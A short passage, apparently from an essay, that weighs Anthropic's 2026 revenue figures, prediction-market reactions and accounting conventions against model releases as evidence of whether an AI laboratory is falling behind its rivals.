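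The third quarter of 2026 was an early test of this argument. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 45% over the quarter, even though its models had topped Artificial Analysis's index in June. If Mowshowitz is right that customers were unhappy with several of Anthropic's models and impressed by OpenAI's Astra, switching costs did not fully protect Anthropic. Mowshowitz also mentions that demand may be seasonal.

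When the disappointing revenue became known, prediction markets implied a fall of only about 4% in Anthropic's value. Mowshowitz thinks this was because investors already knew the models had gone through a weak period. If so, they had learned most of the news from months of public use before they saw the revenue figures. One small price change cannot prove this, since investors may also have expected growth to recover.

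Revenue figures are also weaker evidence than "audited accounts" suggests. US rules require audits of a company's annual accounts but not its quarterly ones. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it was in the same period of 2025, so most of the sales behind its valuation came after the last full year that auditors had to check. Anthropic also counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while a laboratory that counts only what it receives would report $80.

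Financial accounts show how much customers paid and what it cost to serve them, which model releases cannot. But accounts are slower to show that a laboratory is falling behind. If a rival releases a better model in January 2027 while Anthropic's pause continues, people who try both will know within days, but the lost sales may not appear in Anthropic's accounts until the spring.
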